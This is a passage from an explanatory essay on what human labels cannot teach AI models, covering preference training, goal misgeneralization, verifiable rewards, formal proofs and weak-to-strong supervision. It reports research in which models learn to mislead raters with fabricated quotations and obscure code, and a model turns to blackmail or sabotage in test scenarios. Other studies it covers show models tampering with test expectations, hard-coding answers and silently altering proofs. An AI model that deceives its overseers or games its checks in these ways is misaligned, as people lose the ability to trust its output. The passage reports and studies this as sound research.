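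Checking the raters was also difficult. The researchers measured how often raters agreed with each other and sent work back when agreement was too low. They also inspected about 10% of the items themselves, but they didn't speak most of the languages and used machine translation where they could. None of the automatic metrics can show whether a sentence in one of the rarest languages is grammatical or natural. Alastruey and colleagues therefore can't say how many of the 1,200 languages the system writes well enough to be useful, and finding out would require people who speak them.

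## What can input-output pairs not teach, however many are collected?

The table lists limits that would remain even with an unlimited budget for labels. They arise because there are things people cannot write down or judge, or because the pairs do not fully determine what a model should learn. The missing translations in the last section were a milder problem, since speakers of a small language could write them if somebody paid for the work.

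| Limit | More pairs of the same kind | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise a good output but can't produce one | No use | Comparisons between outputs |
| People misjudge outputs, and in similar ways | No use | Better-informed judges, if the task allows any |
| Several rules fit every pair | No use | Examples on which the rules disagree, or reasons |
| The pairs pass on a trait that no reader can see | May strengthen the trait | Tests of the trained model, which may miss it |
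| People disagree about what the right output is | Measure the split more exactly | A decision about whose view counts |

### Recognising a backflip

If a robot were taught to backflip from input-output pairs, the outputs would be the forces to apply at each joint, moment by moment. Hardly anyone could write down even one second of these, but almost anyone can recognise a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability to teach the movement to a simulated one-legged robot without any demonstrations.

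Their program cut clips of one to two seconds from the robot's movements, which were random at first, and showed them to a person in pairs. The person chose the better clip, called it a tie, or declined to compare. A reward model learned to predict these choices by scoring every moment of a clip and adding up the scores:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred to clip 2}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t)\Big)$$

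Here $o_t$ is what the robot senses at moment $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward models for chat assistants, which descend from this work. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning adjusted the robot's behaviour to raise the predicted score, which produced new clips to compare. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

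On eight standard robotics tasks, training a robot with 700 comparisons and no access to the task's score worked nearly as well as training it on the score. Results on seven Atari video games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q\*bert, the program never learned to clear the first level from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. People can compare outputs they couldn't produce themselves, but they still have to be able to judge them.

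The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so the rallies went on and on. The early clips came from an untrained player and showed little of what a good player does. A fixed dataset of any size has this weakness, because it covers an earlier model's behaviour and the new model soon does things that nobody has rated.

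### Wrong answers that convince people

Raters share some weaknesses, and training on their approval makes those weaknesses matter more. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished, and raters approve 20% of the clumsy ones and 70% of the polished ones, or 45% overall. Training on approval makes polished answers more common. Once all the wrong answers are polished, raters approve 70% of them, even though they judge each kind of answer as well as before.

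Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preference training behind chat assistants.) In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

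For the stories, the training signal came from a reward model built either for this task or from general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the signal was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
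| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Raters were making no less effort, since they used the full three minutes on stories from both the earlier and the trained model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained story model fabricated more convincing quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and its faulty programs could pass every test a student tried, whereas the earlier model's typically failed the first one.

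In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the experiment's code. The training program had cut the stories to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model didn't see the story at all. The story model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound correct.

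They reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full story, using a newer Llama model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again in this newer setup, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result seems to have depended on more than one feature of the experiment. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the cuts affected about 30% of the problems.

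Wen and colleagues replied to the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in its forum version. They argued that common training software also cuts long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second argument is partly convincing, because real raters often can't check everything. The first is weaker, because a company would normally let its model read the document it is asked about. The raters in the original study were misled, but the study is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. Fluri and his co-authors accept that the incentive to mislead is real, and that products trained on their users' ratings have already shown this behaviour.

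*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a milder version of this. Preference training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one of the paper's tests, the training also increased the amount of empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements in the model's answers.

A better-informed rater can solve the problem when the story is available and there is time to read it, but some tasks have no such rater. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of judging what experiments on today's AI systems imply about the safety of a more capable one. Experts make systematic errors on such questions, so their approval doesn't show that an answer is correct, and training on it leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward: training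 on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over, and giving the judges help, which a later section covers.

### Reach the coin, or go right

Even perfect judges can't determine which rule a model learns if several rules fit all its training data. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. On such levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, however many levels there are.

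When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the network generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, getting past enemies and obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization: a system's skills carry over to a new situation, but the intended goal does not. The character may still bump into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained on 100,000 levels of this kind got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a baseline player got it in 55.5%, so the trained network probably hadn't learned to seek it.

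Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the network was heading for the wall where the coin used to lie. They made the wall passable, and all 114 times the character reached it, it ran through and kept going right. In another experiment, a network trained to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, although nothing in its training favoured colour over shape.

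In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. The two ministers whom every caption named together posed a similar problem, but those labels were vague, whereas CoinRun's reward is exact and its levels lack variety. Somebody has to think of the rival rule before adding examples that rule it out. This is easy with a coin and a wall, but much harder with ordinary text, where countless things occur together.

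### Language models with the wrong rule

Language models can also learn different rules from the same examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had a model act as a dispatcher in an invented world, picking one of five ships for a trading run. It could choose the most profitable option or follow a seven-rule charter. The researchers first trained copies of a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers. For some copies, the documents described dispatchers who cared about profit, and for others, dispatchers who cared about the charter. The researchers then trained all the copies on 8,192 worked examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

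When the two motives conflicted, the model that had earlier been given text about the charter followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model given text about profit chose profit 92% of the time. The examples were correct under both rules, and the earlier text determined which rule each model applied.

Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut the first model's adherence to the charter from 90% to 13%. The reverse replacement cut the second model's preference for profit from 92% to 46%. A few examples can therefore settle an ambiguity if they are well chosen, or undo much of the earlier training if they are bad. In conversation, the first model endorsed the charter about as often with the replacements as without them, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

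Further training can even make a model fail on questions it could already answer. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model that answered multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" gave the right answer if the question was labelled A and refused if it was labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The researchers then rewarded right answers on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice.

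Their analysis of a simplified case explains why. Let $w_i$ be the probability of character $i$, proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and let $r_i$ be that character's average reward on the training questions. Training changes the adjustable number $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. A character's behaviour on any other question doesn't appear in the formula, so training has no tendency to preserve or improve it. In a version with dates as labels, training on tasks from 2025 left the model performing badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did nothing for 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues built these splits into the model on purpose, so their results prove that such failures are possible and say little about how common they are.

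Anthropic found a less artificial case in Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage when fictional scenarios tempted it to. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. With examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

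Training on conversations in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas was even more efficient. Three million tokens of them matched the effect of about 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Declining to blackmail somebody is consistent with many rules, including "behave well in stories like this one". An explanation of why blackmail is wrong is consistent with fewer of them, which may be why it generalized better.

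Explanations also have limits. Baines and colleagues gave a model examples of only five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read the charter documents and 19% if it hadn't, so reading helped but was a weak substitute for examples. They caution that AI companies may use better methods than theirs.

### Traits that nobody can see in the data

A reader who knew about Alice and Bob could have spotted the problem in the transcripts, but reading the data doesn't reveal subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told a language model that it was obsessed with cats, or gave it some other trait, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers. The data never mentioned cats, yet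 the second model sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and included "Purrfect!" in its answers.

The usual explanation is that both models start from the same parameters, so adjusting the second to produce numbers like those of a cat-obsessed model also makes it slightly more cat-obsessed. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in at least two open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be easier to avoid than it first seemed. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the LoRA explanation is harder to check for its models.

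Someone who knows exactly what is in the training data may still not foresee what a model will learn from it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, did not occur when the code was secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

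The educational version is the most informative part of the experiment because both versions contained flawed code and only the framing differed. A teacher might well write insecure code for a class, but an assistant that gives it to an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious. Without the educational framing, the examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be the kind of assistant that harms people", much as the CoinRun levels fit two goals. This is only one reading of the result, and according to Nature Asia's summary of the 2026 journal version, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks.

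Even a careful reading of the data is therefore not enough to show what a model will learn from it, and collecting more examples from the same source could make the problem worse. Testing the trained model can reveal the trait, but only if someone thinks to test for it, for example by asking a model trained on numbers about its favourite animal.

### When people disagree about the right answer

The tasks so far have had a right output, even if nobody could produce or recognise it, but many requests to a chatbot don't have one. If 60 annotators out of 100 consider a joke harmless and 40 consider it cruel, the majority label is "harmless", the same label as for a joke that offends nobody. Keeping all 100 labels preserves the disagreement but doesn't show what to do about it.

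Preference training has the same difficulty. If 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the reward model learns to score A higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards the higher score, so it tends to give A to everyone. This gap would be the same whether every annotator leaned slightly towards A or 60% firmly wanted A and 40% firmly wanted B, although A is a sensible answer for everyone in the first case and wrong for 40% of people in the second.

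Some of the disagreement may not reflect values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer such questions without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. In data from two preference datasets, removing the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency leaned in one direction, so a larger sample of similar annotators wouldn't remove the bias.

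Dropping those annotators is also a choice about values, since some may have been inconsistent because they found the questions hard. Few developers give outsiders enough information to judge such choices. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major papers on training with human feedback don't report in their methods how much their annotators agreed. Asking people twice, or asking for their reasons, can separate firm views from guesses. When firm views conflict, someone still has to decide whether the chatbot should follow the majority, adapt to each user or decline to take sides.

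## Where can an automatic check replace human judgement?

An automatic check can replace human judgement in training when a program can reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones, as it can in board games, much of programming, and mathematics with short answers or formal proofs. People then don't have to write or grade solutions, but they still have to build the check and choose the problems. If the check is flawed, a model trained against it for long enough tends to learn to produce wrong outputs that pass.

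### One update

The training resembles the last stage of preference training, with a program in place of the reward model. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the program scores each one. Depending on the task, it compares the final number with a known answer, runs the code against tests, passes the proof to a proof checker, or checks who won the game. Reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

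A widely used version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares each answer with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ out of $G$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and three are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of $0.625/0.484 \approx 1.29$, and each wrong one gets $-0.375/0.484 \approx -0.77$. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to each answer's advantage.

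In a toy model with a single adjustable number $z$, where the probability of a correct answer is $p = \sigma(z)$, the update with step size $\eta$ is

$$\Delta z = \frac{\eta}{8}\big[3 \times 1.29 \times (1-p) + 5 \times 0.77 \times p\big] \approx 0.48\,\eta$$

With $\eta = 1$, the model's chance of answering correctly rises from 37.5% to about 49%. Steps in real training are far smaller. DeepSeek's version also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises it for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

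A correct answer counts for more when few answers are correct. If only one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### From games to competition problems

Games were the first major success of this approach. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. The rules determined the winner, and the opponent was always about as strong as the learner. In mathematics there is no opponent, so somebody has to supply problems of the right difficulty.

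DeepSeek trained a base model on problems that people had written, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million answers in all. DeepSeek released the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in January 2025. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked and reconsidered its own steps, although this training contained no examples of how to do that.

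DeepSeek's training data included 26,000 mathematics problems, each with a reference answer. The answers are trusted labels, but very short ones, and the model had to find the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. It also avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that the model being trained could learn to exploit them during long training.

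A check on the final answer reveals little about the reasoning. A response with a wrong step that doesn't affect the final answer still earns full reward, and training reinforces the wrong step along with the rest. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding outcomes alone did not ensure that a model's answer depended on its written reasoning, or that another model could work out the answer from that reasoning.

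### Problems that a model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the human-written problems as well. One model both proposes and solves tasks about short Python programs. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check that the task makes sense and that the answer is right.

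The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves. For any other task, the reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so a task solved three times out of eight gives a reward of 0.625. With this training, two seven-billion-parameter models improved by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks, although the training used only code.

The proposer's reward is flawed because it is highest for tasks that the solver almost never gets right, whatever makes them hard. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. In long runs, the proposer increasingly proposed convoluted theorems that were useless for training the solver, and more than 80% of them ended in a string of "or" clauses. To fix this, the researchers had another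 copy of the model score each proposed theorem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved one. After 200 rounds, a model with seven billion parameters solved more of about 3,300 target problems than a model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. People developed the scoring instructions by repeatedly reading the generated problems, identifying their flaws and revising the prompt.

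Problems that a model sets for itself also need a filter. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used tasks like those in *Absolute Zero* and normally admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% with this filter, but fell below 1% without it, even when the reward compared answers with the program's actual output. The proposer had begun to write programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer running them, so a correct prediction could go unrewarded.

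Researchers have since extended the method beyond Python puzzles. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model invents optimisation problems in words, along with the equations and code to solve them. It then has to reconstruct the equations and code from the words alone.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean removes the obstacle that made DeepSeek leave out proofs. Its core, a small program called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. But few mathematical problems exist in Lean, and translating them by hand is slow. For Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). There are more statements than problems because one problem can have many translations. A wrong translation is often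 still usable for practice, since a proof of it is valid, though for a different statement. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof and a geometry system together reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

By late 2026, computer-checked results extended from competition problems to famous open ones. AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind presented in May, resolved 9 of 353 open problems stated in Lean. In September, OpenAI published a Lean-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The same month, FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) announced a complete Lean version of Grigori Perelman's proof. Mathematicians and AI agents had written most of the Lean version in half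 a month. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

A reader can trust such a theorem without knowing how the model was trained, but Lean certifies only the formal statement. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem establishes one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The theorem does not cover the further result that there are infinitely many such spheres. OpenAI also gave a second proof, using a method that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop. Morrison's *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) notes that this proof has no Lean version yet and invites readers to help write one.

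The written proof can also differ from the checked one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof about a cubic polynomial into Lean. The chatbot corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof. The researchers also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, such as a lemma whose Lean version needs one more derivative than the written version. The theorem is proved either way, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument can't rely on Lean to have checked it.

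### Stating the theorem

A valid proof is useless if the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The Lean statement is false if it omits the condition that the set is not empty. If it puts "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order, it requires only that each value be no greater than some value, which is trivially true because each value is no greater than itself. The second mistake is worse for training, because the model gets full reward for a trivial proof.

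Mistakes in formal problem statements are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) checked five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their programs found 398 defects that a computer could certify, such as statements with counterexamples or contradictory assumptions. Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 in the natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a statement that looks right can mean something else. The paper also describes a bug outside Lean's kernel that let at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 pass without ordinary checking.

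Models can miss these errors when they review their own work. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to put statistical learning theory into Lean, three false statements survived several rounds of AI review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples.

The human work that remains therefore varies from system to system.

| System | Source of the problems | Check | Work left to people |
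|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | Rules of the game | Supplying the rules |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Exams, competitions and other collections | Reference answers and tests | Writing most of the problems and reference answers |
| *Absolute Zero* | The model | Running the code | Choosing the kinds of task and designing the rewards |
| AlphaProof | Human problems, translated by a model | Lean | Writing the original problems |
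| AlphaProof Nexus | Open problems stated in Lean | Lean | Choosing problems and validating solutions |

The last entry comes from Aarhus University, where the mathematician Gergely Bérczi did that work and helped write readable versions of the proofs. In terms of the four jobs, the check now provides the judgement that labels used to provide. Specifying the task becomes harder, because a program follows what its author wrote even when the author meant something else.

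### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new or only gets it to use abilities it already has, which is called elicitation. One test is to give the original model many attempts at each problem and measure its pass@k score, the share of problems it solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence for elicitation, the Limit-of-RLVR study. Training often improved pass@1, but when the models had many attempts at each problem (large $k$), the trained models solved no more problems than their base models, and sometimes fewer. The update rule helps explain this, because every answer to a problem the model never solves gets an advantage of zero, so training can only reinforce solutions the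 model already produces. Training also makes the answers less varied, which can eliminate rare solutions. DeepSeek attributes much of its success to the potential of the base model, whose training data included many worked solutions from the web.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for the other side, that training a model on steps it can already manage lets it build chains of reasoning it couldn't produce before. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate per step to 90%, it completes the proof about 4% of the time.

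The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as an ability. Large-$k$ tests can also overstate the base model's ability when answers are short, since hundreds of attempts will sometimes hit the right number by luck. Requiring Lean proofs rules out most such luck, and on those tasks Bailey and colleagues' method outperformed both ordinary reinforcement learning and drawing more samples. Standard training on a fixed set of problems may mostly elicit abilities the base model already has, as the Limit-of-RLVR results suggest, while training that builds up from easier problems can go beyond them. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the dispute, because they also depended on better base models and enormous amounts of search.

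### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal in ways its designers did not want. For code, the signal is usually a set of tests, and no set covers every case. The update rule makes this worse on hard problems. If seven of eight attempts fail without cheating and the eighth passes by recognising the test's input, the rule gives the eighth an advantage of 2.65.

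*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often real tests accept wrong solutions. The study used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source projects, and told models to write fixes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 did this on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. These figures count any passing fix that behaved differently from the official one. On 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's fix differed on a case that the bug report described. A test suite that is good enough for one model may therefore be inadequate for its successor.

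These models had instructions to cheat, but wrong fixes also turn up in ordinary training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had been used to train an open coding model. All had passed their tests, and all differed from the official fix. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong, and other reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%. One solution checked for the random numbers used in the test and returned the answers from a table written into its code. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), 3.7% of a Qwen model's attempts at coding tasks tampered with the tests' expected results, and 30% fitted the code too closely to the visible tests. The first group passed and earned the reward 47% of the time and the second 52%, compared with an average of 60%.

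The harm to training is less clear. Rajan cites an experiment in which leaky tests changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. He also cites research in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave more broadly. Both findings can be true, since a model can stay accurate on ordinary problems and still learn to cheat on ones it can't solve.

Better tests help, but models can't yet write them reliably without supervision. In Rajan's experiment, 62% of the tests that a model wrote to block wrong fixes also rejected the official fix. If a known correct solution is available, running each new test on it catches this mistake. Another approach is to plant loopholes and record when a model uses one, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does in 89 coding environments. This detects cheating automatically, but only when the model uses a planted loophole.

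### Tasks without a checker

Gains carry over well between tasks with definite answers, such as from code to mathematics in *Absolute Zero*, but much less to ordinary requests. DeepSeek tested its models at each stage of building R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero. The last two columns show AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, which use a language model to judge responses to everyday requests.

| Model and latest training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
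|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: automatic checks only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| First version of R1: a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Second: automatic checks | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Third: fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Final R1: automatic checks and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Adding automatic checks to the first version raised the mathematics score by 15 points, while one measure of everyday responses rose by 6 and the other fell by 4. The large gains on those two measures came with the conversational examples and in the final stage, which added reward models. Some of the final gain on ArenaHard, one of the two measures, may be superficial, because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons that another model made using ArenaHard's prompt format. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards for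 only the last 400 steps because longer training risked reward hacking, and it says a dependable reward is hard to build for writing.

### Checklists as rewards

When no program can judge a response, a rubric splits the judgement into smaller ones that a language model might be able to make. For a parent's question about a feverish child, a rubric might give three points for asking the child's age, five for saying when to see a doctor, and two for not recommending leftover antibiotics. A model judges each item, and a response that meets only the first two earns 8 out of 10. A rubric usually applies to one prompt, unlike the general principles behind AI feedback.

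Experts write some rubrics and models write others. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) draws on specialists' feedback. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model generates a checklist for each instruction. Its own method adapts the criteria to each pair of responses under a general "meta-rubric". For writing, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one system that generates requirements for each long piece and another that trains a judge on principles of good writing. It also reports that combining rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

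Judges don't always apply a rubric correctly. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that in medical tasks they gave high scores for information or actions missing from the response, and that explicitly checking for the required content improved the results. But a more careful judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's gains were mostly on items that reward a response for including something. A rubric can easily list what a good answer about a fever should contain, but not every false statement it should avoid, so a response that adds one loses no points unless the rubric happens to mention it.

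## Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

A weak supervisor can train a stronger model to outperform the supervisor if the model already has most of the necessary ability from pretraining. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. It matters most for tasks that no program can check and that people judge badly, because the labels for those tasks will come from someone less capable than the model. The improvement varies widely between tasks, and measuring it requires trusted labels, which these hard-to-judge tasks lack.

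### A small model in place of people

The experiment of real interest would have people label data for a model that can do the task better than they can, but then nobody could score the result. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, ran a substitute in which a small model stands in for the people. They chose tasks with trusted labels and proceeded as follows:

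1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on the trusted labels for half of the training data. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, with whatever mistakes it makes.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on trusted labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best that the large model can do with full supervision.

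The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

With a supervisor that is right 60% of the time, a student that reaches 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is $15/30 = 0.5$. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as trusted ones.

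The supervisor's errors, like those of other model annotators, are mostly systematic, so the usual remedies for random noise did little. Burns and colleagues tried a loss designed to withstand noisy labels and saw no improvement. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were.

### Results from 2023

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The three kinds of task were yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense (22 sets), chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred.

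| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Typically about 0.5 with GPT-4 as the student | An added loss term: nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 with a supervisor closer in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the responses: 0.1 to 0.2 more |

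For chess, a small model labelled puzzles to train a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on. This helped because models learned well from supervisors only slightly weaker than themselves. The same method brought only small gains on the language questions and none in reward modelling.

The result for reward modelling is the discouraging one, because chat assistants depend most on human judgement for that task. The experiment's models are long out of date, but it is still the reference point for later work.

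### Letting the student disagree

The loss term that raised PGR on the language questions rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. Let $p$ be the probability the student gives to "yes", $w$ the probability the supervisor gives to it, and $\hat p$ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The confidence loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(p, w) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(p, \hat p)$$

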